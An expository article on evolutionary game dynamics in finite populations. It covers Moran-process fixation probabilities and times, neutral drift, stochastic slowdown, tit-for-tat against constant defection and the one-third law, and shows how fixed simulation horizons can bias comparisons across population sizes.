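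$$t = N\,\frac{r+1}{r-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{(1-r^{-k})(1-r^{-(N-k)})}{k\,(1-r^{-N})}.$$

The table gives the result for a lone cooperator that takes over, next to the time for a newcomer with no advantage.

| Members | Steps, $r = 1.1$ | Generations, $r = 1.1$ | Steps, equal fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,600 | 56 | 9,900 |
| 225 | 16,800 | 74 | 50,400 |
| 400 | 34,800 | 87 | 159,600 |

### Where the time goes

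With 400 members, a successful run spends an average of 42 steps at exactly 200 cooperators, 365 at one cooperator and 401 at one defector. The number of cooperators moves away from 200 about 21 times in all, and away from a single defector only about twice, but each stay at 200 is much shorter. At 200 a change comes every 2 steps, while with a lone defector it comes only every 210 steps or so, because that defector is seldom drawn to reproduce or die. The stretches with at most 40 cooperators or at most 40 defectors take up 16,500 of the 34,800 steps.

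These two stretches determine how the takeover time grows with $N$. When $m$ defectors remain and $m$ is not very small, the run spends about $\frac{r}{r-1}\cdot\frac{N}{m}$ steps at that number. Summing $1/m$ over all values of $m$ gives roughly $\ln N$, so the end of the takeover takes about $\frac{r}{r-1}N\ln N$ steps. By the same reasoning, the beginning takes about $\frac{1}{r-1}N\ln N$ steps.

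Antal and Scheuring also treat games in which the favoured strategy's lead varies. If it is $r_0$ times as fit as its rival when it is rare and $r_1$ times as fit when it is common, and both ratios are above 1, their result for large populations is

$$t \approx \left(\frac{1}{r_0 - 1} + \frac{r_1}{r_1 - 1}\right) N \ln N.$$

Fixation time therefore grows as $N \ln N$ in steps and as $\ln N$ in generations. For $r_0 = r_1 = 1.1$, the bracket is $10 + 11 = 21$. The formula overestimates the time at the sizes used here because runs return less often to the lowest and highest counts. For 400 members, it gives 50,300 steps instead of 34,800. A closer approximation for $r = 1.1$ is $21N(\ln N - 1.8)$.

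The bracket is also large, and the takeover slow, if a strategy has only a small advantage either when it is rare or when it is common. Suppose a strategy is twice as fit as its rival when rare. The bracket is 3.5 if the strategy is still 67% fitter when common, but about 51 if it is only 2% fitter. Antal and Scheuring found that in games where the advantage shrinks this much, a takeover in a small population can take longer than it would if payoffs had no effect. Takeover by cooperators on a lattice may be similarly slow if their advantage over the last few defectors is very small.

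The beginning and end of a takeover also matter outside well-mixed populations. *Effect of the degree of an initial mutant in Moran processes* (2023) studied random networks, such as one with 500 members who had eight neighbours each on average. When the newcomer's line died out, the population spent most of the run with few newcomers. When the newcomers took over, the beginning and end both added a lot to the total time, so the first newcomer's position made no difference to the fixation time.

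### Most lone cooperators still fail

A lone cooperator with a 10% advantage rarely takes over. For constant $r$, the fixation probability is

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 - 1/r}{1 - r^{-N}}.$$

As $N$ grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the probability approaches $1 - 1/r$, which is about 0.09 for $r = 1.1$. The probability is already almost at this limit with 100 members, so increasing the population to a million barely changes it. In a population of five it is 0.24, close to the 0.20 that chance alone would give.

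A lone cooperator's chance of taking over stays well below 1 because its risk of dying out is greatest at the start. The first time the number of cooperators changes, it falls to zero with probability $1/(1+r)$, or 48%, whatever the population size. In a large population, $m$ cooperators take over with probability $1 - r^{-m}$, which is 61% for ten and 95% for 32. This probability depends on the number of cooperators rather than their share of the population, so 32 cooperators are about as likely to take over a population of a million as one of a few hundred.

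Antal and Scheuring show that the limit is $1 - 1/r_0$ if the advantage varies with the strategy's share of the population. A favoured strategy can therefore be likely to fail just because its advantage is small while it is rare, however large it would later become.

### Why the weaker strategy is no slower

When this population has 100 members, a lone defector takes over about once in 138,000 attempts. When it succeeds, it needs 5,600 steps on average, the same as a lone cooperator. This follows from the sum above, because a run from $N-1$ cooperators down to 0 also passes through every number and spends $1/e_n$ steps at each. Antal and Scheuring give a second proof, which reverses the paths and establishes a stronger result.

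In a population of four, a lone cooperator can take over in five steps, with the number of cooperators going 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. Removing the final 4, reversing the rest and adding a 0 at the end gives 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, in which a lone defector takes over, also in five steps. The same procedure pairs every takeover by a lone cooperator with exactly one takeover by a lone defector, of the same length.

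The two paths differ in probability. Between any two neighbouring numbers, the first path makes one more move up than down and the second makes one more move down than up. All the other moves occur equally often in both and cancel, as do the steps in which nothing changes. What remains is

$$\frac{\text{probability of the reversed path}}{\text{probability of the original}} = \frac{T_1^-\,T_2^-\cdots T_{N-1}^-}{T_1^+\,T_2^+\cdots T_{N-1}^+} = \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}.$$

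This factor is the same for every pair. With $r = 1.1$ and 100 members, it is about 1/12,500, so a lone defector is that much less likely to take over than a lone cooperator. Because short and long takeovers become rarer by the same factor, the whole distribution of fixation times, including the mean, is the same for both strategies.

Taylor, Iwasa and Nowak (2006), in *A symmetry of fixation times in evolutionary dynamics*, found this symmetry independently and showed where it fails. It does not hold in models that replace the whole population at once, except when selection is weak, and it generally does not hold when a strategy starts from more than one copy. For example, two favoured newcomers usually take over faster than two disfavoured ones. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues trace the symmetry to work by Maruyama and Kimura in the 1970s. They show that, among networks, it holds only where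 all members are linked to each other or where they form a ring. In those two cases, a lone newcomer's fixation time is longest at equal fitness, so an advantage and a disadvantage both shorten it.

### Ten thousand steps in three populations

In this case, half the population cooperates at the start, cooperators have fitness 1.1 and defectors have fitness 1, and each run stops after 10,000 steps. Cooperators that start at half the population have almost no risk of dying out early, so if they don't take over in a run, it is almost always because the run ended too soon.

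The average course of such a run follows from the step probabilities. Writing $s = r - 1$ for the advantage, here 0.1, the number of cooperators rises per step by an average of $T^+ - T^-$. The share $x$ therefore changes per generation at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = \frac{s\,x(1-x)}{1+sx}.$$

The denominator is the population's average fitness. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* derives this kind of equation and the more common kind, which has no denominator, from different rules for reproduction and copying. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that dividing by average fitness changes how fast the shares move but not where they settle.

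Starting from one half, the solution is

$$\ln(2x) - (1+s)\ln\bigl(2(1-x)\bigr) = s\tau.$$

Setting $1 - x = 1/N$ gives the time at which the curve reaches one defector. The table compares this time with the mean fixation time from the same start, calculated using the same kind of sum as before.

| Members | Curve reaches one defector | Mean fixation time | Share of cooperators at step 10,000, on the curve |
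|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 steps | 3,300 steps | nearly 100% |
| 225 | 13,200 steps | 9,100 steps | 98% |
| 400 | 26,100 steps | 18,400 steps | 91% |

At the horizon, the curve for 225 members still has about 4 defectors and the one for 400 members about 36.

The curve lags behind the mean fixation time because it roughly follows the average over many runs, and a few runs with many defectors can keep that average high. When the curve reaches one defector, about nine runs in ten have none left, and the others have around ten each. A forecast based on the curve alone would therefore predict too few fixations. With 225 members, it would predict none by step 10,000, although the mean fixation time is shorter than that.

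The fraction of runs that fix within the time limit also depends on how widely fixation times vary. *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs* derives the shape of the distribution for large well-mixed populations. The slow beginning and the slow end each add a waiting time with a long right tail, and the wait at the end is $r$ times as long. The derived distribution closely matched a million simulated takeovers in populations of 5,000 with $r = 1.1$. When cooperators start as half the population, only the slow end matters much, and the standard deviation of its waiting time is about 14 generations at any population size.

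Given this shape and the exact means, a rough estimate is that cooperators would have reached fixation within 10,000 steps in about 99% of the runs with 100 members, about two thirds of those with 225, and only a few per cent of those with 400.

The probability that cooperators eventually take over rises slightly with population size. When they start as half the population, they win 99.2% of runs with 100 members and practically all runs with 225 or 400. But as the population grows, the share of runs they win by step 10,000 falls from nearly all to nearly none. Fixations fell less steeply in Johnson and Smirnov's runs, but those runs pooled many different advantages.

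A lower threshold would remove most of the difference. On the curve, cooperators reach 90% after 23.6 generations at every population size, which is about 9,400 steps even with 400 members.

### How long the horizon has to be

Once defectors are rare, their number shrinks by a fraction $s/(1+s)$ per generation, about 9% here. Cutting it to a tenth takes 25 generations, whether that means going from 200 to 20 or from 20 to 2. A population ten times as large needs one more such cut, which is why the time in generations grows with the logarithm of $N$. For a start at half, the curve is down to one defector after about

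$$\frac{1+s}{s}\,N\ln N \text{ steps},$$

or roughly $N \ln N$ divided by the advantage when the advantage is small. With 400 members and $s = 0.1$ this gives 26,400 steps, close to the 26,100 in the table. A horizon of this length would catch about nine takeovers in ten, and a few more generations would catch most of the rest.

To treat populations of 100 and 400 alike, the horizon has to grow by a factor of

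$$\frac{400 \ln 400}{100 \ln 100} \approx 5.2.$$

If 10,000 steps are right for the smaller population, the larger one needs about 52,000. Running both for the same number of generations would give the larger one 40,000 steps, which is much closer than 10,000 but still somewhat short.

The necessary horizon depends as much on the cooperators' advantage as on population size. Halving the advantage to 5% nearly doubles the horizon, to about 50,000 steps for 400 members. If a simulation tests many payoffs with the same horizon, it will therefore leave the most runs unresolved where the advantage is smallest. A table of fixations may then show a sharp boundary between success and failure that reflects the horizon more than the payoffs. The rule assumes an advantage well above $1/N$. With a smaller advantage, changes in the number of cooperators are mostly due to chance for most of the run, and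 fixation time grows at a rate closer to $N^2$.

Comparisons with smooth equations need the same care because, as Chalub and Souza explain, an equation for very large populations keeps both selection and drift only if the fitness difference shrinks as $N$ grows. Here the difference stays at 10%, so drift loses its influence over the middle of the run as the population grows. It still determines whether a lone newcomer survives and when the last defector disappears.

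### The same delay with the roles reversed

The calculation does not depend on which strategy is called cooperation. If defectors have fitness 1.1 and cooperators have fitness 1, and a population of 400 starts with equal numbers of each, again only a few per cent of runs are resolved by step 10,000. Defectors have won those runs, and the other runs are heading towards defection.

Counting only fixations by cooperators would often fail to distinguish the two cases. With seven runs per setting, as in Johnson and Smirnov's study, disfavoured cooperators would never fix, and favoured ones probably wouldn't either. The fraction of unresolved runs would be the same in both cases. The share of cooperators would clearly differ, at about 91% when they are favoured and 9% when they are disfavoured.

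Even the share can mislead if the population started out lopsided, as in the earlier example with 380 cooperators among 400. If defectors have the 10% advantage there, the curve still shows 62% of the population cooperating at step 10,000, and the last cooperator does not disappear until about step 38,000.

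## Nearly equal payoffs, where chance decides

From an even start, a strategy with a 10% advantage almost always wins in a population of a hundred or more. Many real advantages are probably much smaller. Altrock and Traulsen (2009) point out in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* that most evolutionary change involves only small differences in fitness. As the advantage shrinks, drift replaces selection as the main cause of change. The number of steps to takeover then grows roughly as $N^2$ instead of $N \ln N$, and the winner depends less on the payoffs.

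### When payoffs make no difference

If both strategies have fitness 1 and $j$ of the $N$ members are cooperators, a step adds a cooperator with probability $j(N-j)/N^2$ and removes one with the same probability.

At equal fitness, the fixation probability of $j$ cooperators is $j/N$. This is because everyone in the population will eventually descend from a single member of the starting population, and each member has the same chance, $1/N$, of being that ancestor.

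The fixation time follows from $e_n$, the chance that a step spent at $n$ cooperators is the last one there. At equal fitness every $q$ is 1, so $L_n = n$, $R_n = N-n$ and

$$e_n = \frac{n(N-n)}{N^2}\left(\frac{1}{N-n} + \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{1}{N}.$$

A run therefore spends $N$ steps on average at every number of newcomers it reaches. The number changes more often near the middle than near either end, but it also returns more often to values it has left, and these two effects cancel exactly. A lone newcomer that takes over passes through $N-1$ numbers, so its fixation time averages $N(N-1)$ steps. This average has to leave out runs in which the newcomer's strategy dies out, because including them would make the mean time to takeover by that strategy infinite (Chakraborty, 2026, *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*).

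From an even start, a run may end without reaching every number, so each number counts in proportion to the chance of reaching it. The expected number of cooperators stays at $N/2$, so a run must reach a higher number $j$ before 0 with probability $(N/2)/j$. The numbers below $N/2$ mirror those above it. The absorption time is therefore

$$t_{N/2} = N\left(1 + N\sum_{j=N/2+1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{j}\right) \approx N^2 \ln 2.$$

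Chakraborty derives an exact formula for any starting number by considering where the next step can lead. For 100, 225 and 400 members, it gives about 6,880, 35,000 and 110,700 steps, or 69, 155 and 277 generations. Because the two strategies are interchangeable here, these are also the fixation times for each strategy.

### Ten thousand steps of drift

The fraction of runs still unresolved at a given horizon depends on the whole distribution of times. Baxter, Blythe and McKane, in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, give an exact solution of the equation for drift in a large population. If $s$ is the number of steps divided by $N^2$, the fraction of runs still unresolved from an even start is

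$$1.5\,e^{-2s} - 0.875\,e^{-12s} + 0.6875\,e^{-30s} - \dots$$

The table applies this to a horizon of 10,000 steps.

| Members | Unresolved | Cooperators fixed | Defectors fixed | Mean share of cooperators | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 46 points |
| 225 | 93% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 50% | 29 points |
| 400 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 50% | 17 points |

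As populations grow, the share of runs in which cooperators take over before the time limit falls from 40% to almost none. The time limit accounts for the whole fall, since the payoffs favour neither type and cooperators would eventually take over in half the runs at every population size.

The mean share of cooperators stays at 50% because a step is always as likely to add a cooperator as to remove one, but the share in a single run does change. With 100 members, the mean is mostly an average of populations that have become all cooperators or all defectors. With 400, nearly every population is still mixed, and the shares are scattered around 50%.

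This lets us check whether drift alone could explain a result. In Johnson and Smirnov's lattice runs with 400 organisms, cooperators ended above three quarters of the population 84.4% of the time. Their mean final share must therefore have been at least 63%, even if the other runs ended with no cooperators. If the runs started with equal numbers, drift alone would have left the mean at about 50%. From the same start in a well-mixed population of 400, cooperators would have ended above three quarters in only about 8% of runs under drift alone. So unless cooperators started well ahead, something other than drift was favouring them.

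Neutral runs take more generations to resolve in larger populations, so giving every population the same number of generations would not make the runs comparable. After 100 generations, 20% of runs are unresolved in populations of 100, 61% in populations of 225 and 87% in populations of 400. Runs must last about $1.7N^2$ steps for 95% of them to resolve, or 17,000 steps for a population of 100 and 272,000 for a population of 400.

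### The edge of neutral evolution

Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009), in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, studied how small a payoff difference has to be for a population to behave like this in a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, each member's fitness is 1 plus its average payoff, and payoffs are small. Defectors are fitter by the cost $c$, whatever the share of cooperators. The population starts with equal numbers of each strategy and follows the Moran process until one of them is extinct. Cremer and colleagues measure the mean absorption time in generations and call it the extinction time.

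Drift alone would end the run after about $0.7N$ generations. Selection reduces the ratio of cooperators to defectors by a factor of about 2.7 every $1/c$ generations. If the population is much smaller than $1/c$, drift usually ends the run before selection has much effect, and the extinction time grows in proportion to $N$. If the population is much larger than $1/c$, selection steadily shrinks the group of cooperators, and the extinction time grows only as $\ln N$.

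Cremer and colleagues derived a formula for the extinction time and checked it against simulations. All their curves had the same shape once they had rescaled time and population size by $1/c$. They placed the boundary between the two kinds of growth at

$$N = \frac{2.5}{c}$$

and called it the edge of neutral evolution. A cost of 1% puts it at 250 members, and a cost of 10% at only 25. The figure 2.5 comes from inspecting the curve, which bends gradually, so it marks a region more than an exact point.

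Their expression for the fixation probability of cooperators simplifies to $1/(1+e^{cN/2})$. The next table uses this expression and their equation for the extinction time, with $c = 0.01$.

| Members | Chance that cooperators take over | Mean extinction time in generations | The same with equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 68 | 69 |
| 225 | 25% | 143 | 156 |
| 400 | 12% | 219 | 277 |
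| 1,000 | 0.7% | 317 | 693 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 521 | 6,931 |

From 1,000 members to 10,000, the neutral time grows tenfold, while the time with a 1% cost grows by less than two thirds.

Below the edge, payoffs have little effect on how long a run lasts, but they can still greatly affect who wins. With 225 members, the extinction time is only 8% shorter than with equal payoffs, but the cooperators' chance of winning falls from a half to a quarter. A simulated extinction time close to the neutral value is therefore poor evidence that selection is absent.

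Cremer and colleagues also found games in which the extinction time grows as $\sqrt{N}$. For example, suppose defectors' advantage over cooperators is $d$ when nearly everyone cooperates and shrinks in proportion to the share of cooperators. With $n$ cooperators left, selection needs roughly $N/(dn)$ generations to reduce their number substantially, and drift needs roughly $n$. Selection therefore causes most of the decline at first. Once $n$ falls to about $\sqrt{N/d}$, drift takes over and eliminates the remaining cooperators in about $\sqrt{N/d}$ generations.

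### Cooperators that last although selection opposes them

Cremer and colleagues conclude that drift gives cooperators a real chance of taking over and lets them coexist with defectors for much longer than they could under strong selection.

The table supports the first of these for small populations. With 100 members and a 1% cost, cooperators win 38% of runs even though they are always less fit. With 1,000 members, they win less than 1%.

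When the cost of cooperating is fixed, cooperators and defectors coexist for longer in a larger population, lasting 68 generations with 100 members and 521 with 10,000. Drift prolongs coexistence only compared with stronger selection in a population of the same size. Cremer and colleagues simulated 1,000 members with costs of 0.1% and 10%, for which their equation gives mean times of about 680 and 52 generations. Cooperators last longer at the lower cost because selection against them is weaker.

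Cooperators can survive in a small population for many generations without any hidden advantage. Selection may be too slow to have removed them yet, or the population may have drifted to full cooperation by luck, which small populations have a good chance of doing.

Weak selection against cooperators can be hard to detect over a short horizon. In a population of 400 that starts with half cooperators and has a 1% cost, the mean share of cooperators falls to about 44% after 10,000 steps. The standard deviation between runs is about 17 points. Johnson and Smirnov used seven runs for each setting, and the mean of seven runs would have a standard error of 6.5 points, which is larger than the fall of about 6 points. It would take about 35 runs for the expected fall to be twice the standard error.

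Cremer and colleagues note that payoffs in nature change, sometimes before either strategy has died out. The time to extinction may then matter more than which strategy would eventually have won.

### How weak selection changes the two times

A weak payoff difference affects the absorption time and the fixation time differently. Altrock and Traulsen write the newcomer's average payoff minus the resident's as $ui + v$, where $i$ is the number of newcomers. This difference is close to $v$ when newcomers are rare, and each additional newcomer changes it by $u$.

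For the Moran process with a small selection strength $w$, they find that a lone newcomer's absorption time $t$ and fixation time $t^{\text{fix}}$ are approximately

$$t \approx N H_{N-1} + \frac{w v N}{2}\,(N + 1 - 2H_N),$$

$$t^{\text{fix}} \approx N(N-1) - \frac{w u N^2 (N-1)(N-2)}{36},$$

where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$. The absorption time depends only on $v$ and the fixation time only on $u$. Their numerical examples suggest that the approximation works while the selection strength is of the order of $1/N$ or less.

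At nearly equal fitness, a lone newcomer's line dies out in about $N-1$ runs out of $N$, usually while it is still rare. These runs mostly determine the absorption time, so the newcomer's payoff when rare matters most. A disadvantage shortens the absorption time because the line dies out sooner. For example, with 100 members and $wv = -0.002$, it falls from 518 steps to 509. An advantage lengthens it because the line survives longer and takes over more often.

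To first order, the fixation time does not depend on $v$, because a lone newcomer takes equally long to fix whichever strategy it uses. If the advantage $v$ is constant, swapping the strategies changes $v$ to $-v$ but leaves the fixation time the same. A term proportional to $v$ would change sign, so it must be zero.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed benefit and cost, defectors' payoff exceeds cooperators' by the same amount whatever the share of cooperators, so $u = 0$. Weak selection then has almost no effect on how long a successful takeover takes, although it changes how often one happens.

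### When a small advantage slows takeover

If $u$ is negative, the newcomer's fitness advantage shrinks as its numbers grow, and the formula gives a fixation time above the neutral value. This can happen even if the newcomer is fitter than the residents at every stage, but not if its advantage is constant. Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen named this effect *stochastic slowdown* in *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes* (2010).

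*The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* explains the slowdown with a toy model of a population with four members. The number of newcomers starts at 1 and goes up or down by one at each step. The odds of going up or down are always even at 2 and 3, and vary only at 1.

| Chance of going up from 1 | Takeover without returning to 1 | Takeover after at least one return | All takeovers | Mean steps to takeover |
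|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 60% | 20% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 5.4 |

Improving the odds makes takeover more likely but also slower on average. A run risks extinction each time it has only one cooperator. A run that takes over without returning to that point faces the risk once, so the better odds make it 1.2 times as likely. A run that returns twice faces the risk three times and becomes $1.2^3$, or about 1.7, times as likely. Slow runs therefore benefit most. Many of them would have died out at even odds, but they now count as takeovers and raise the average time.

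The same article gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma with 20 members. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator loses 0.1. A lone defector is ahead by about 4.1, but the defectors' lead shrinks to about 0.4 when one cooperator remains. Without selection, a successful takeover takes 380 steps. Weak selection lengthens this by up to about 4%, to roughly 395 steps, although it favours defectors throughout. Once the selection strength exceeds about 0.07, takeover is faster than without selection, and under extremely strong selection it takes about 71 steps.

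The explanation is less simple in this game than in the toy model. A neutral takeover spends an average of 20 steps at each number of defectors. A takeover under weak selection spends fewer steps at low numbers, where defectors have a large advantage, and more at high numbers, where they have almost none. When selection is weak enough, the whole takeover is slower than a neutral one because the time added near the end exceeds the time saved at the start.

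The delay can be larger in other models. Altrock and colleagues studied one in which the newcomer's advantage disappears above a certain share. In a population of 20 where the advantage lasted only up to 11 newcomers, the delay was about 10%. For some other models and thresholds, it reached 400%. They also found a slowdown in simulated populations of 1,000 in which all members were replaced at once.

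The slowdown probably does not explain why larger populations fix less often at the same payoffs. The range of selection strengths that produces it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the upper limit would fall from about 0.07 with 20 members to roughly 0.0035 with 400, so the same selection strength that slows takeover in the small population may well speed it up in the large one. The 4% delay is also tiny compared with the sixteenfold increase in neutral fixation time from 100 members to 400.

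## Tit-for-tat against constant defection

A lone cooperator with a steady 10% advantage is about as likely to take over a population of a million as one of a hundred, though takeover takes longer in the larger population. The odds can be much worse for cooperators that are at a disadvantage to defectors when rare and gain an advantage only when common. A lone cooperator's descendants must then multiply despite selection against them, and in a larger population they must reach a greater number before selection favors them. Allowing more time does not help, because the descendants usually die out within a few generations.

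In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) studied such a case using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet for several rounds. One strategy, *tit-for-tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The other defects in every round.

### A threshold of one in seventeen

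In one example, two cooperators earn 3 each per round and two defectors earn 1 each. When only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each pair plays ten rounds on average.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Payoff to a constant defector | 14 | 10 |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in all ten rounds and each earn $10 \times 3 = 30$. When tit-for-tat meets a defector, it earns 0 in the first round and the defector earns 5. Both then earn 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for totals of 9 and 14.

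If a share $x$ of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the average payoffs are

$$30x + 9(1-x) = 9 + 21x \qquad\text{and}\qquad 14x + 10(1-x) = 10 + 4x.$$

The two payoffs are equal when $17x = 1$. Tit-for-tat earns less than constant defection when its share of the population is below 1/17, or about 6%, and more when its share is above that, which makes this a coordination game. With the same payoffs per round and $n$ rounds, the threshold is $1/(2n-3)$. It falls from 1/5 with four rounds to 1/197 with a hundred, because tit-for-tat has more rounds to recover its first-round loss.

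In a finite population, a tit-for-tat player cannot play against itself, which raises the threshold by about one player. Tit-for-tat is ahead once it has more than $(N+20)/17$ players, or at least 8 in a population of 100, 25 in one of 400 and 61 in one of 1,000.

In the equations for infinite populations, tit-for-tat's share always shrinks to zero if it starts below the threshold. But in a finite population that starts with a single tit-for-tat player, chance births and deaths can raise the share above the threshold.

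### How the chance falls with population size

Suppose fitness equals payoff, which is the strongest selection the linear rule allows. The next table gives the exact fixation probability of one tit-for-tat player among defectors, followed by the mean fixation time. The last row uses approximations for large populations.

| Members | Fixation probability | Compared with $1/N$ | Fixation time in steps | In generations |
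|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2% | 4.2 times | 2,200 | 22 |
| 225 | 1.8% | 4.0 times | 7,100 | 32 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 3.0 times | 16,200 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.074% | 0.7 times | 59,000 | 59 |
| 10,000 | $4 \times 10^{-16}$ | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ times | about 1.1 million | about 110 |

A neutral newcomer has a $1/N$ chance of taking over a population of $N$ members. Tit-for-tat's chance is highest relative to this at around 140 members, where it is about 4.3 times $1/N$. It falls below $1/N$ at about 880 members.

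Very small populations are bad for tit-for-tat too. In a population of two, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defector 14, and there is no other tit-for-tat player whose cooperation could offset the difference. Nowak (2006), in *Games in Finite Populations*, describes this as an effect of spite, in which helping the only competitor is a serious disadvantage. Populations of intermediate size are therefore the best place for cooperation to start.

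The fixation probability of a lone newcomer is

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_{N-1}},$$

where $q_k$ is, as before, the product of the fitness ratios $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_k$. Below the threshold defectors are fitter, so every ratio is above 1 and the $q$'s grow. Above it they shrink. The largest $q$ is therefore at the threshold, and in a large population its logarithm is approximately

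$$N\int_0^{1/17} \ln\frac{10+4x}{9+21x}\,dx \approx 0.0030\,N.$$

A rough calculation confirms the number. The logarithm starts at $\ln(10/9) \approx 0.105$ and falls almost linearly to zero at the threshold, so its average is about 0.053. Multiplying this by 1/17 gives 0.0031.

Antal and Scheuring show that the terms near the largest one add a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. With the constant worked out for this game,

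$$\phi_1 \approx \frac{0.48}{\sqrt{N}\,e^{0.0030N}}.$$

The exponential factor alone divides the chance of takeover by ten for every 760 or so extra members. At 100 members it reduces the chance by only a quarter, which is why tit-for-tat still does well at that size. The exponent depends heavily on how long relationships last. With a hundred rounds it is only about 0.000026 per member, because the threshold is closer and the early disadvantage is smaller. The barrier then matters only in populations of tens of thousands.

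### Rare takeovers that are quick

As the population grows from 100 members to 10,000, the fixation probability falls by a factor of about a hundred trillion, while the fixation time in generations grows only fivefold. Antal and Scheuring found that fixation time in coordination games grows as $N \ln N$ steps, as it does for a strategy with a steady advantage. They also calculated the fixation time for about 50,000 random sets of payoffs at each population size up to 100, and in coordination games it never exceeded the neutral time of $N(N-1)$ steps.

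Lines that take over after climbing against selection are mostly those that rose quickly, because a line that stays small for a long time usually dies out. This fits with fixation times being the same in both directions. If a lone defector took over a population of tit-for-tat players, selection would help it at the end by removing the last of them. Successful lines slow down a second time around the threshold, where the two strategies earn nearly the same.

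With 400 members, these takeovers take 16,200 steps on average, so stopping every run after 10,000 steps would miss many of them. If the runs were long enough, cooperators would take over in about 0.75% of them. In the other 99.25%, the population returns to all defectors, usually within a few generations.

### The one-third law

Selection can favour tit-for-tat's takeover even though it works against tit-for-tat at the start. Nowak and colleagues found a simple condition for this when selection is weak. Let $\Delta_i$ be the newcomers' average payoff minus the residents' when there are $i$ newcomers. With a small selection strength $w$, each fitness ratio is about $1 - w\Delta_i$, and so

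$$q_k \approx 1 - w(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_k).$$

The first gap, $\Delta_1$, appears in all of $q_1$ to $q_{N-1}$, while $\Delta_{N-1}$ appears only in the last of them. Adding up the $q$'s gives

$$\frac{1}{\phi_1} \approx N - w\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(N-i)\,\Delta_i.$$

The fixation probability is above $1/N$ when the sum on the right is positive. The gaps $\Delta_i$ at low $i$ have the most weight because many lineages die out before reaching high numbers. The weighted average of $i$ is $(N+1)/3$. Since $\Delta_i$ is linear in $i$, the sum is positive exactly when the newcomers would be ahead at $i = (N+1)/3$.

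In a large population, selection therefore favours takeover by a lone newcomer if the threshold share is below one third, a result known as the *one-third law*. If the threshold is between one third and two thirds, selection opposes takeover by a lone newcomer of either strategy.

Tit-for-tat's threshold of 1/17 is well below one third. In small populations the exact condition is $(N+20)/17 < (N+1)/3$, which holds for four or more members. Nowak and colleagues also solve the condition for the number of rounds. With these payoffs, the players need more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, more than 6.75 in one of four, and more than 3 in a large one.

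Tit-for-tat should have an above-neutral chance in any large population under this law, yet in the table its chance falls below $1/N$ at about 880 members. The law also requires weak selection, and the larger the population, the weaker selection must be. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006), in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, showed that whether the law holds depends on the product $Nw$. The law holds if $Nw$ is much smaller than 1. If $Nw$ is much larger than 1, selection never favours replacing one strategy by the other in a coordination game, which agrees with the classical theory for infinite populations. They found the same two limits in the Moran process, in a model where one player copies another, and in one that replaces the whole population at once.

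So for any fixed selection strength, the one-third law fails in a large enough population. With $w = 0.001$ instead of 1, tit-for-tat's chance of taking over stays above $1/N$ only up to about 95,000 members. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with a much narrower range. The threshold is 2/9, again below one third, but under strong selection the newcomer's chance is above $1/N$ only in populations of 10 to 76.

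Even a favoured newcomer can have very little chance. In a population of 50,000, twice the neutral chance is one in 25,000.

### Starting on either side of the threshold

Population size has the opposite effect on cooperators who start above the threshold. The next table gives the probability that tit-for-tat eventually takes over when it starts with 2% or 10% of the population, again with fitness equal to payoff.

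| Members | Starting share 2% | Starting share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | 55% |
| 400 | 8.6% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 94% |
| 10,000 | about 0.00002% | over 99.999% |

Chance strongly affects the outcome in a population of 100, where the two starting points are only eight players apart, on either side of the threshold. In a population of 10,000, the same starting shares are hundreds of players from the threshold, so selection almost always determines the outcome.

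The effect of population size on cooperation therefore depends on whether an experimenter fixes the initial number of tit-for-tat players or their initial share. Larger populations appear to hurt cooperation if every simulation starts with one tit-for-tat player, but to help it if every simulation starts with 10%. Many simulations start with equal numbers of each strategy, which puts tit-for-tat far above its threshold, so a run that is unresolved at the horizon is very probably on its way to cooperation.

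### Games in which a lone newcomer gains from company

A lone newcomer's chance of taking over can rise with population size in absolute terms, not just relative to $1/N$. In *More can be better*, Pires and Broom (2022) examined all 24 rankings of the four payoffs in a game between two strategies, mostly under strong selection. For nine rankings, they proved that the newcomer's fixation probability always falls as the population grows. For three more, systematic tests found no exception. For the other twelve, it can rise over some range of population sizes.

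Those twelve include every ranking in which selection preserves both strategies. They also include a lone defector among cooperators in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whose chance of fixation can fall at first and then rise towards a fixed positive value. Pires and Broom suggest that earlier researchers largely missed such rises because they concentrated on weak selection.

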